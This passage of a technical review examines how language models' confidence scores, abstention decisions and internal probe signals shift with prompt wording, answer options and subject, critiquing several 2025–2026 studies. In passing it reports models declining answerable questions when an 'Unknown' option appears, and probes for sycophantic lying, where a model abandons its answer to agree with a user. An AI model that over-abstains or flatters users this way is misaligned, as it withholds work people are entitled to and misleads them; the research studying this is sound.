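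The calculation leaves out any instruction that led to an answer with a different meaning from the one under the default instruction, as judged by a language model. On TriviaQA, 88% of the instructions were kept, but on PopQA, where the models were least accurate, only 64% were, so over a third of these small changes in wording appeared to change the answer. Robustness measures how steady confidence is when the answer stays the same, which is reasonable, but it excludes the cases where rewording had the largest effect.

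A second measure, *sensitivity*, tests whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. The researchers drew ten answers to each question by random sampling, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether confidence differed more between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group. Verbalised confidence scored between 0.03 and 0.08, while P(True), which has the model judge a particular answer, scored between 0.18 and 0.28. P(IK) necessarily scored zero because it depends only on the question.

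High robustness is much less reassuring when sensitivity is low. Suppose a new wording changes a model's answer from the Nore to the Barrow, but the model states 95% confidence both times. The user can't tell from the score that anything has gone wrong. A third measure, *stability*, measures whether different phrasings of the same answer get the same confidence. Across methods and models, its rank correlation with sensitivity was −0.80, so estimators with steady scores across phrasings tended to be those whose scores hardly changed when the answer did.

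Sensitivity ignores the direction of the difference, so a method that gives more confidence to the wrong answer scores as well as one that gives more to the right answer. Xia and colleagues partly address this by separating cases where the two groups of answers differed in correctness from cases where they didn't. For P(True), sensitivity was 0.35 when correctness differed and 0.23 when it didn't. For verbalised confidence, it was 0.09 and 0.08, so the models' stated confidence depended very little on whether one of the answers was right.

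### How an estimator can ignore the answer and look calibrated

A simulation in the same paper shows that ordinary calibration tests can miss this failure completely. It has 100,000 imaginary questions with ten answers each. Each question has a difficulty $d$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability $1-d$.

One estimator assigns the same confidence, $1-d$, to every answer to a question, where $d$ is the question's difficulty. If the difficulty is 0.3, all ten answers get 70%, including the three or so that are wrong. Across the whole set, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, so the calibration error is almost zero (0.01 in the simulation). The estimator's AUROC, the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, is 0.83 because right answers come more often from easy questions, which get higher confidence.

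The estimator's sensitivity is zero. A tester could not tell from its calibration error or AUROC that it cannot choose between two answers to the same question.

That may not matter for deciding whether to attempt a question. It is a problem when people read the number as confidence in the answer they have just received, or when a system uses it to choose between answers to two wordings.

### How robustness of 0.99 and overlap of 0.27 can both be right

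The three studies changed different parts of the prompt. Rewording the instruction "answer the question" is less likely to change which facts a model recalls than rewording the question itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding extra spaces is an even smaller change. When Zhao and colleagues added them to the academic questions, the harmonic mean for the "none of the above" method on OLMo 2 was only 0.32.

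A larger part of the explanation is that a small change in a score can reverse a decision based on it. For example, a model might state 94% confidence in every answer under one wording and 96% under another. The standard deviation for each question would be 0.01, so robustness would be 0.99. But a system that declines to answer whenever confidence is below 95% would decline every question under the first wording and none under the second, so decision consistency would be zero.

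A high average can hide large swings on a few questions. Average robustness would also be 0.99 if confidence jumped between 0 and 1 on 2% of questions and never moved on the rest. Jumps this large occurred in two examples that Xia and colleagues examine closely. In both, verbalised confidence had a robustness of 0.5, the lowest possible value, even though the models' answers kept the same meaning under all ten instructions.

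Thresholds are more fragile when scores are bunched together. If a model gives nearly all its answers between 90% and 100%, a useful threshold has to fall within that band, where a shift of two or three points can change many decisions. Bunching also makes the scores look robust, because they have little room to move. The bunched scores of Matta and colleagues' Qwen model and the 0.98 cut-offs in Zhao and colleagues' tests both point to this problem.

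A check on newer models can be read in the same two ways. In *Look It Up*, whose current version reports experiments from August 2026, Kale (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for confidence in their answers to 100 factual questions. One instruction told the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany its answer with a confidence score in the same range. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable, which is fair for the calibration averages that the check was meant to support.

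Even with a correlation of 0.85, rewording the instruction can change which questions a system declines. If the scores followed a bell curve and the system declined everything below the median, about 18% of questions would be answered under one instruction and declined under the other. Decision consistency would be 0.82 and rejected-set overlap 0.70. Real confidence scores don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform shifts. If the second instruction lowered every score by 20 points, the correlation would be 1, but a system with a fixed threshold would decline far more questions.

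The test on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed one instruction but reworded no questions, so it doesn't show how often the leading models of late 2026 switch between answering and declining when someone paraphrases a question. Extrapolating from older models is risky. GPT-4.1 had fewer grade changes than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but GPT-4.1-mini had the fewest of the three, largely because it almost never declined.

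### Limits that models set for themselves

In all these tests, the researchers chose the initial questions. *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) instead has models set their own limits on what they can do, then examines whether those limits are consistent. This avoids imposing a human view of what a language model should be able to do.

Kale and Nadadur report that Mistral Large and GPT-4o "are not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time". This could mean that the models are unsure more than 80% of the time, or that they are sure no more than 80% of the time, which would be a far milder result. They also found that models were overconfident on some kinds of task and too cautious on others, and that their self-knowledge was weakest on questions involving time and on understanding context.

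This kind of inconsistency differs from sensitivity to wording. A model could describe its abilities the same way however the question is phrased and still fail at tasks it had called feasible. It could also state very narrow limits and always stay within them, much as Qwen 2.5 7B stays consistent on SimpleQA by declining to answer.

### What a sound test needs

The paraphrases have to ask the same question. Five people checked about 1,250 of the pairs used by Faghih and colleagues, and on SimpleQA their judgements matched the automatic filter for 96.9%. But even if only 3.1% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has eight, about 22% of questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. Not every fault changes the grade, but such faults could account for a fair amount of a 30% disagreement rate. The mismatch rate is less affected because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes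 the most common grade.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by requiring GPT-5 to approve every paraphrase as well. They conclude that the pattern holds under this stricter filter. It does for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, whose mismatch rate was 12.7% before and 12.8% after. But the rate fell considerably for stronger models, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bad paraphrases may therefore account for a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in better models. The test graded mathematics answers as right or wrong, so the share could be different for abstention.

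A tester should also turn off random sampling, as Xia and colleagues did for robustness and Faghih and colleagues did throughout. Zhao and colleagues left in a little randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to 0.1. Hosted models can give different replies to an identical prompt even at a temperature of zero, so a test needs a repeat-run baseline. If a model changes its decision on 4% of questions when the same prompt is repeated and on 14% when the prompt is paraphrased, only about 10 percentage points are due to the paraphrase.

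The disagreement rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance for a different grade. Rates from studies with different numbers of paraphrases therefore can't be compared directly. The chance that two random wordings disagree depends much less on that number. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this chance is 14%, while the disagreement rate is 30%. The lower figure is closer to what matters to two people who ask the same thing in different words.

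Grading errors can also look like effects of rewording. On 200 items, the automatic judge used by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4o, agreed with two people on 93% and 90% of the correctness labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. If a judge mislabels 5% of replies, with each error independent of the others, two replies that should get the same correctness label will get different ones almost 10% of the time, which is more than the total mismatch rate of some models.

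Requiring several judges to agree reduces these errors but can leave questions without a usable grade. Faghih and colleagues had usable grades for 1,040 of their 1,129 SimpleQA questions with GPT-4.1, but for only 840 with Qwen 3 32B in reasoning mode. Replies the judges disagree on probably include many that half answer and half decline, such as "I'm not certain, but it may be the Nore". Those replies fall on the boundary between what the model says it knows and what it says it doesn't, so a test of that boundary should have people grade them instead of dropping them.

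## How much abstention is caused by the instructions and the answer options?

A test of abstention has to give the model some way to decline, usually an instruction that permits "I don't know" or an extra answer option. Either can itself make the model decline. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how much abstention an extra option causes on questions that all have answers.

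### Adding "Unknown"

The main test used 1,000 logic puzzles, half from a computer-generated set called FLD and half from a human-written set called FOLIO. Each puzzle lists facts and a conclusion, and the model must judge the conclusion true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did the puzzles once with only those two options and once with a third, "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO).

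With "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to 60%, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the puzzles. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% and the model abstained on 69.4% of the puzzles. It was smallest for Gemini on FOLIO, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 79.2%.

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions on science, medicine, logic and general academic subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Lettered options don't explain the difference between these results and those on the logic puzzles, because the models abstained on the puzzles about as often with lettered choices (A for true, B for false, C for unknown) as without them.

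Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" (a shade of blue). The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving "Unknown" to a different position in the list changed its share by at most 4.1 points. The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstention, whatever the option means, and call this effect *abstention inflation*.

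The percentages may not hold for the public models with the same names. A partner company ran the models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones, for reasons not yet clear.

### An option that changes the question

The prompts with and without "Unknown" differed in their instructions as well as their answer options. For FLD, the instruction without "Unknown" was to decide whether the conclusion was true or false given the facts, while the instruction with it was to decide whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". The "Cerulean" prompts kept the second instruction and changed only the label. A model given those three verdicts and the labels "True", "False" and "Cerulean" can work out by elimination that "Cerulean" means "undetermined".

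The random-word result shows that models can work out what an odd label stands for. To show that a meaningless option is enough, the researchers would have had to add "Cerulean" to the original true-or-false instruction. The comparison with four-option questions has a similar flaw, because the instruction stayed the same when the fifth option was added.

Both sets include puzzles for which "Unknown" is the correct answer because the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. The three models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on those puzzles and 34.5% of the time on the others. A model that wrongly chooses it may have misjudged the puzzle rather than admitted ignorance. Removing the option also gives the model information, since it can then assume that the facts either prove or disprove the conclusion.

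This affects how to interpret a follow-up in which the researchers asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the puzzle had been too difficult or that the facts were insufficient to determine an answer. They chose the second reply for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and the puzzle set. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of self-knowledge, because the models could often solve the same puzzles. But "undetermined" in logic means that the facts are insufficient, so a model that had overlooked a proof would give the same reply.

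### Were the abstentions mistakes?

Ling and colleagues made the models answer true or false on the puzzles where they had abstained. About 66% of these answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing and the models' usual 79%. The models could therefore do better than chance on the puzzles they had declined, but they had tended to decline the ones they were worse at.

The 66% probably also overestimates what the models would have scored by answering in the first place, because the new prompt showed each model its earlier reply, urged it to pay more attention and told it that the puzzle could be solved. In the main results, the "Unknown" option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones per hundred puzzles. If the models' other answers stayed about the same, they had originally got about 58% of the declined puzzles right.

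Whether the models should have declined depends on the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. With $L$ at 1, the extra option lowered the average score from about 59 to 54 points per hundred puzzles. With $L$ at 3, it raised the score from about 18 to 42. The break-even value of $L$ is about 1.4, or about 1.9 if the models had a 66% chance of solving the puzzles they declined. The prompts stated no penalty, so neither declining nor always answering was clearly wrong.

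The average also hides large differences between models and puzzle sets. When GPT-5.4-nano had to answer the FLD puzzles it had declined, it got only 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so it seems to have had almost no idea about them. These puzzles make up about a third of all the abstentions in the study. Ling and colleagues nevertheless present this model's results on FLD as their clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty, because it declined more puzzles than it had originally solved. The evidence for over-abstention is much stronger where forced answers were right more often, up to 83.4% for one combination of model and puzzle set.

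Ling and colleagues estimate that at least 32% of the abstentions hid an answer that the model knew. They get this from the forced accuracy: if a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guesses the rest,

$$0.66=\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

so $\alpha$ is 0.32. This assumes that the model either knows an answer for certain or has no idea. If it instead had a 66% chance on every puzzle, the formula would still give 32%, even though the model wasn't certain of any answer. The figure is therefore not the strict lower bound they call it.

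The models also tended to abstain on the same puzzles. When the researchers repeated the prompt three times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of the puzzles they had declined, compared with 8.2% expected by chance. Either a stable bias towards "Unknown" or stable differences in difficulty would produce this pattern. The models abstained more on puzzles that needed longer proofs, but difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because they sometimes abstained on more than 20% of puzzles that took only one to three steps.

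### Did the models find the answer and then discard it?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often work out the right answer and then replace it with "Unknown" in their final answer. To test this, they used a small language model to classify the models' written reasoning as supporting true, false or neither. Across all the puzzles, when the models could answer "Unknown", accuracy fell by about 20 points, but the share of reasoning that didn't support the right label rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

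On the puzzles where the models abstained, 40.6% of the reasoning supported the right label and 37.4% supported the opposite one. When the reasoning favored either label, it was therefore right 52% of the time, which is no better than an even split, according to an appendix. On the same puzzles without the option to abstain, the figure was 58%, so the option seems to have made the reasoning itself a little worse.

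Two of their examples show how this could happen. In one FOLIO puzzle, Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, all employees and wage earners are human, and Jack is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion to be judged is that he is a thing and an iPhone. The right label is "False", because Jack is human and so can't be a phone if "either... or" rules out being both. GPT-5.4-nano missed this and answered "Uncertain", reasoning that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone. Ling and colleagues count its reasoning as having reached the right label, because it describes a case in which the conclusion fails. But such a case shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts, which is a reason to answer "Uncertain".

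In the other example, an FLD puzzle, the same model built a complete proof from five facts when it had to choose between true and false. When "Unknown" was also an option, it failed to find one link and stopped before reaching an answer.

The researchers also examined the layers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with the *logit lens*. This technique applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show which word each would favour if it were the last. They measured the log of the ratio between the probability of "UNKNOWN" and that of "PROVED" and "DISPROVED", with and without "UNKNOWN" as an option in the prompt. Including the option raised this log ratio, averaged over the last eight layers, by 13.9 in the version trained on example replies to instructions, 4.7 in the version with no such training, and 0.6 in one trained directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for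 good answers.

These results suggest that training on example replies makes the models respond more strongly to the "UNKNOWN" option, but they don't show that the late layers override a correct answer. Only one of the two prompts mentions "UNKNOWN" and tells the model when to choose it, so a model that follows instructions should give the word a higher probability under that prompt. The researchers also didn't check whether the middle layers contained the right answer, and they acknowledge that they inferred this indirectly.

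A comparison of four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 suggests that *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also contributes to abstention. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both accuracy on the puzzles and abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the increase in abstention almost disappeared. Ling and colleagues suspect that training examples reward "Unknown" equally whether a puzzle has no answer or the model failed to find it, but they did not test this with a training experiment. Since their three main models are all cheaper versions of larger ones, the leading models may show a much smaller effect.

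### Confidence and the decision rule

Models can decline many four-option questions if the instructions encourage it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models first had to choose an answer. They then saw the questions again with a fifth option for declining, along with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that "It's better to be safe than sorry". Every question had a correct answer, but the models declined 27% to 82% of them.

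The instruction made GPT-4o decline 56.6% of the questions, but not very selectively. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. Per hundred questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones, which is worth doing only if $L$ is above about 1.5.

Kumaran and colleagues explain these decisions in two stages. The model first forms some level of confidence in its answer, then applies a decision rule that compares this confidence with a threshold. The rule is gradual:

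$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $T$ the threshold and $\tau$ a number that sets how gradual the change is. Suppose $T$ is 60% and $\tau$ is 20 points. The model then declines half the time when its confidence is 60%, 27% of the time when it is 80%, and 73% of the time when it is 40%. Two models with the same confidence can behave very differently if their thresholds differ.

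To test the first stage, the researchers measured each model's confidence before giving it the option to decline. They used the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled using a separate set of questions. In all four models, this confidence predicted which questions the model would later decline. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's general difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the question's subject and phrasing. The confidence that models stated in words also helped to predict abstention, though it was a less accurate guide to whether an answer was right.

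This is good evidence that abstention depends partly on something the model computed before it saw the extra option. However, the relationship is weak. For GPT-4o, confidence alone had a *pseudo-R²*, a measure of how much a statistical model improves on a constant prediction, of only 0.106. The estimated threshold is also uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues report about 77%, but their coefficients for a rule based on confidence alone imply 56%.

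To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it read the questions. They took the average difference in activations between cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and cases where it preferred one only slightly, then added or subtracted that difference. This *activation steering* moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. They attribute about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in the decision rule.

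That division is less informative than it looks, because the measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that probability is the highest. An intervention that directly made the model more or less likely to choose that option would therefore count as a change in confidence. The experiment shows that some activations control whether Gemma answers, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two stages.

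### Telling the model where to draw the line

Kumaran and colleagues also tried to change the second stage directly. They told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and raised that threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, although Gemma first needed a different prompt. The confidence measured earlier, without an abstention option, still predicted which questions the models declined. For GPT-4o, confidence and the stated threshold affected abstention about equally.

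The models didn't apply the thresholds exactly. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Gemma at about 54% and GPT-4o at 46%.

The prompt that made GPT-4o abstain had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80% and only about 34% above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With the threshold at 100%, 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used one that made it decline every question. This was a reasonable way to get enough abstentions to study, but the main Gemma results therefore come from a wording chosen because it made the model abstain.

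Models may have more difficulty acting on a penalty than on a threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed how often the models abstained or their stated confidence. An added instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

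The confidence scores contained useful information. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Wang and colleagues themselves applied the best threshold for each penalty to the models' stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because the models were overconfident.

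The models that Kalai and colleagues tested did usually abstain more as the penalty rose, but the prompt also stated a confidence target. A model may be able to follow "answer only if you are more than 75% confident" without working out that a penalty of 3 implies the same threshold. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the stated target is only a possible explanation for their different results.

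### Which stage does the wording disturb?

The evidence suggests that instructions and answer options affect abstention mainly by changing the model's decision rule. The Gemma paraphrases show this most clearly. With the threshold at 100%, a model should decline every question, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. Yet with seven of the 20 wordings, Gemma declined no more than 80% of the time. A change in confidence can't explain this, because no level of confidence would have justified an answer.

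The same instruction can also affect models very differently. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told two models that answer questions about images to reply "unanswerable" when an image didn't support an answer. LLaVA 1.6, which has 7 billion parameters, declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 33.2% without the instruction, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B hardly changed. It declined 16.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 12.6%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones went from 43.4% to 43.0%.

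The same study tested three labels for LLaVA's abstention option. The model correctly chose "Unanswerable" on 33.2% of the unanswerable questions and "No listed answer is supported by the image" on 32.7%. The reported figure for "The image does not provide enough information" is 46.1%. If that is right, the label matters more here than in the logic puzzles, but the reported results for this label are inconsistent. Hasanov and colleagues summarise each result with the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. They report a harmonic mean of 34.8% for this label, but the two accuracies they give imply 38.4%. If the harmonic mean and the answerable accuracy are correct, the model chose the label on only about 37% of the unanswerable questions.

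The main purpose of their check was to see whether steering LLaVA's activations helps under every label, and the error affects that result too. They report that steering raises the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points under each label, but the accuracies they give for the inconsistent label imply that the harmonic mean falls from 38.4% to 36.4%.

An extra option can also affect the first stage. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to decline, GPT-4o's original answer remained the most probable of the real answers on only 82% of questions. In all four models, the probabilities of the real answers shifted more on questions the model went on to decline. DeepSeek's original answer remained the most probable on 92% of the questions it answered and 67% of those it declined. The added option seems to change the models' answers most when their initial confidence was low.

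Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, found the same kind of instability in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding "I don't know" to four-option questions changed the models' choices on about 29% of them, but the models rarely chose the new option. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen changed 21 of its wrong answers to a different listed answer and only 2 to "I don't know". (The new option appeared at a random position, so some of the changes may be due to the altered order.)

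Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used this instability to decide when to abstain. Their method asks each question with and without "I don't know" as an option, and declines to answer if the model's choice changes. Across their tests, this removed about 20 wrong answers and 9 right ones per hundred questions. The changes were therefore informative about what the models knew, even though the models almost never said they didn't know.

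## Why do a model's internal signs of knowledge depend on wording and subject?

A model's activations can contain information about whether an answer is right even when the model never says it is unsure. If that information took the same form for every wording and subject, developers could use it to make models abstain consistently. Studies disagree about whether it does, partly because they test their probes differently.

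### Transferring a probe and retraining it

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers, often a few thousand, for every token (a word or part of a word). A *linear probe* takes the list $h$ at one position, usually the last, and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate right answers from wrong ones in a set of labelled examples. The weights define a direction, and the score rises as $h$ moves along it. A non-linear probe is a small neural network that can also learn more complicated patterns.

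Suppose the list had only two numbers. On trivia, the first number is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is irrelevant. On chemistry, the two numbers swap roles. A probe trained on trivia relies on the first number, so its AUROC on chemistry is 0.5, no better than chance. Retraining the probe on chemistry examples raises the AUROC to 1. If chemistry instead used the first number with its sign reversed, the trivia probe's AUROC there would be 0, because it would rank every wrong answer above every right one.

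If a probe trained on one dataset does badly on another, it has failed to *transfer*, but this doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. Retraining the probe on the new data can show that the information is still there, though the retrained probe may be relying on a shortcut, such as the length of the answers. If the retrained probe also does badly, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple or have too few training examples. A developer whose users ask unpredictable questions still needs the original probe to transfer, because retraining requires answers already marked right or wrong.

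Studies also differ in whether they probe a model's activations for the truth of a statement it is shown or for the correctness of its own answer. The second is closer to self-knowledge.

### Text that looks unlike the training data

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on each altered version of a text, so their results reflect the information in the models itself. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four main datasets: simple true-or-false statements, academic questions (MMLU), science questions that need some reasoning (OpenBookQA) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For the last three, they joined each question to one possible answer. They then added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, or machine-translated them into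 French and Spanish.

To measure how unlike the training data a text was, they used *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely matched how rare the phrases were in that text.

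For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements. Their AUROCs fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43, −0.46 and −0.64. On the four datasets, the non-linear probe's AUROC started between 0.75 and 0.98, and its slopes ranged from −0.43 to −1.76, with the steepest on MMLU.

The sizes of these slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't be steeper than −1. They also give a different slope, −0.53, elsewhere for what appears to be the same MMLU test. Slopes varied widely between models too, from −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B to an almost flat −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. The evidence that the signal usually weakens is much better than the evidence on how fast it weakens.

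The signal weakened even on questions the model could answer. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their normal form, the AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply as it did across all the questions. The signal held up fairly well in sociology and marketing but declined sharply in world history, and familiarity of the text didn't explain the difference.

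A serious objection is that these alterations aren't paraphrases. Negation reverses whether a statement is true. Heavy typos can make a word unrecognisable, so the model may fail to parse the question even if it still encodes the fact. Haller and colleagues accept that some of the changes are unnatural, and explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but look unlike the training text.

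Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *The Confidence Manifold*. They made five paraphrases of each answer to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it hadn't seen. This suggests that ordinary paraphrasing leaves most of the signal readable, although they reworded only the answers, not the questions. Haller and colleagues' findings are better evidence about garbled or very unusual text than about three normal ways of asking for the river in Kilkenny.

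Their negation result still shows how much the type of test matters. The non-linear probe did as well as before when it was retrained on negated statements, whereas earlier studies found large losses when they transferred probes from positive statements to negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced such a failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero, so the probes ranked the false statements above the true ones. These probes may have been detecting whether the city and country match, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement.

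By contrast, translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did, even with retraining. Either the models represent truth less clearly in French and Spanish or the machine translations contained mistakes.

Poulis and colleagues found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction of the probes and could improve how well they transferred between factual tasks. A probe trained under one set of instructions may therefore be less reliable under another, even if the question stays the same.

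### One direction or many?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) probed models' own answers to seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred reasonably well between three sets of general knowledge questions but poorly between most other pairs of sets, especially those involving biology or mathematics.

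To find out why, the researchers compared the probes' directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, as in the trivia and chemistry example. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general knowledge sets, scored above 0.7. They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the remaining weights fell on the same activations.

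"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. In this model's 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 would be substantial overlap. The researchers' most direct evidence is that a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. But a probe trained on all seven came close to the specialised ones, so one direction can work for very different tasks if its training includes them.

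Cho and colleagues separated the two kinds of test more clearly. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). Then they trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on a dataset left out of training. The table gives the average AUROC on the three sets for six of their eight models.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
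|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Retraining the probe on each dataset separately also recovered a signal, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.96 depending on the model and dataset. The gap between the TruthfulQA probe and the retrained probes was largest on HaluEval, a test for made-up answers. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than chance, while a retrained probe scored 0.99, so the information was readable but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probe had learned.

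Joint training had little benefit for the GPT-2 models, which were the smallest in the study and the only ones without instruction tuning. Either difference could be the reason. The study applied all its probes to right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets rather than answers the models had produced.

Cho and colleagues found that mixed training worked better than training a probe on one unrelated dataset, while Azizian and colleagues found that it worked worse than training a probe on the target task. Both can be right because they made different comparisons. Azizian and colleagues also included mathematics, and probes trained on factual questions may transfer less well to it. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple factual statements became readable in early to middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic and counting statements became readable only in later layers.

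Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised directions coexist. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than those in most of these studies. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the others. The same probes failed (AUROC about 0.55) on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lying.

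The researchers then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each probe still worked on the kind of truth it was trained on, but its performance fell towards chance on the others. This is positive evidence for specialised directions, which a failed transfer alone can't provide.

They also show why plain cosine similarity can mislead. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, the second hardly affects either score, and the probes agree almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

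$$\text{similarity}=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. In the example this comes to 0.998. In their experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the plain version.

The 98% is less of a discovery than it seems, because this formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on those data is nearly perfect on them, so any other probe whose scores closely match must also do well. The formula usefully corrects the claim that low cosine similarity means separate signals, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a direction.

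### Shortcuts in the answers

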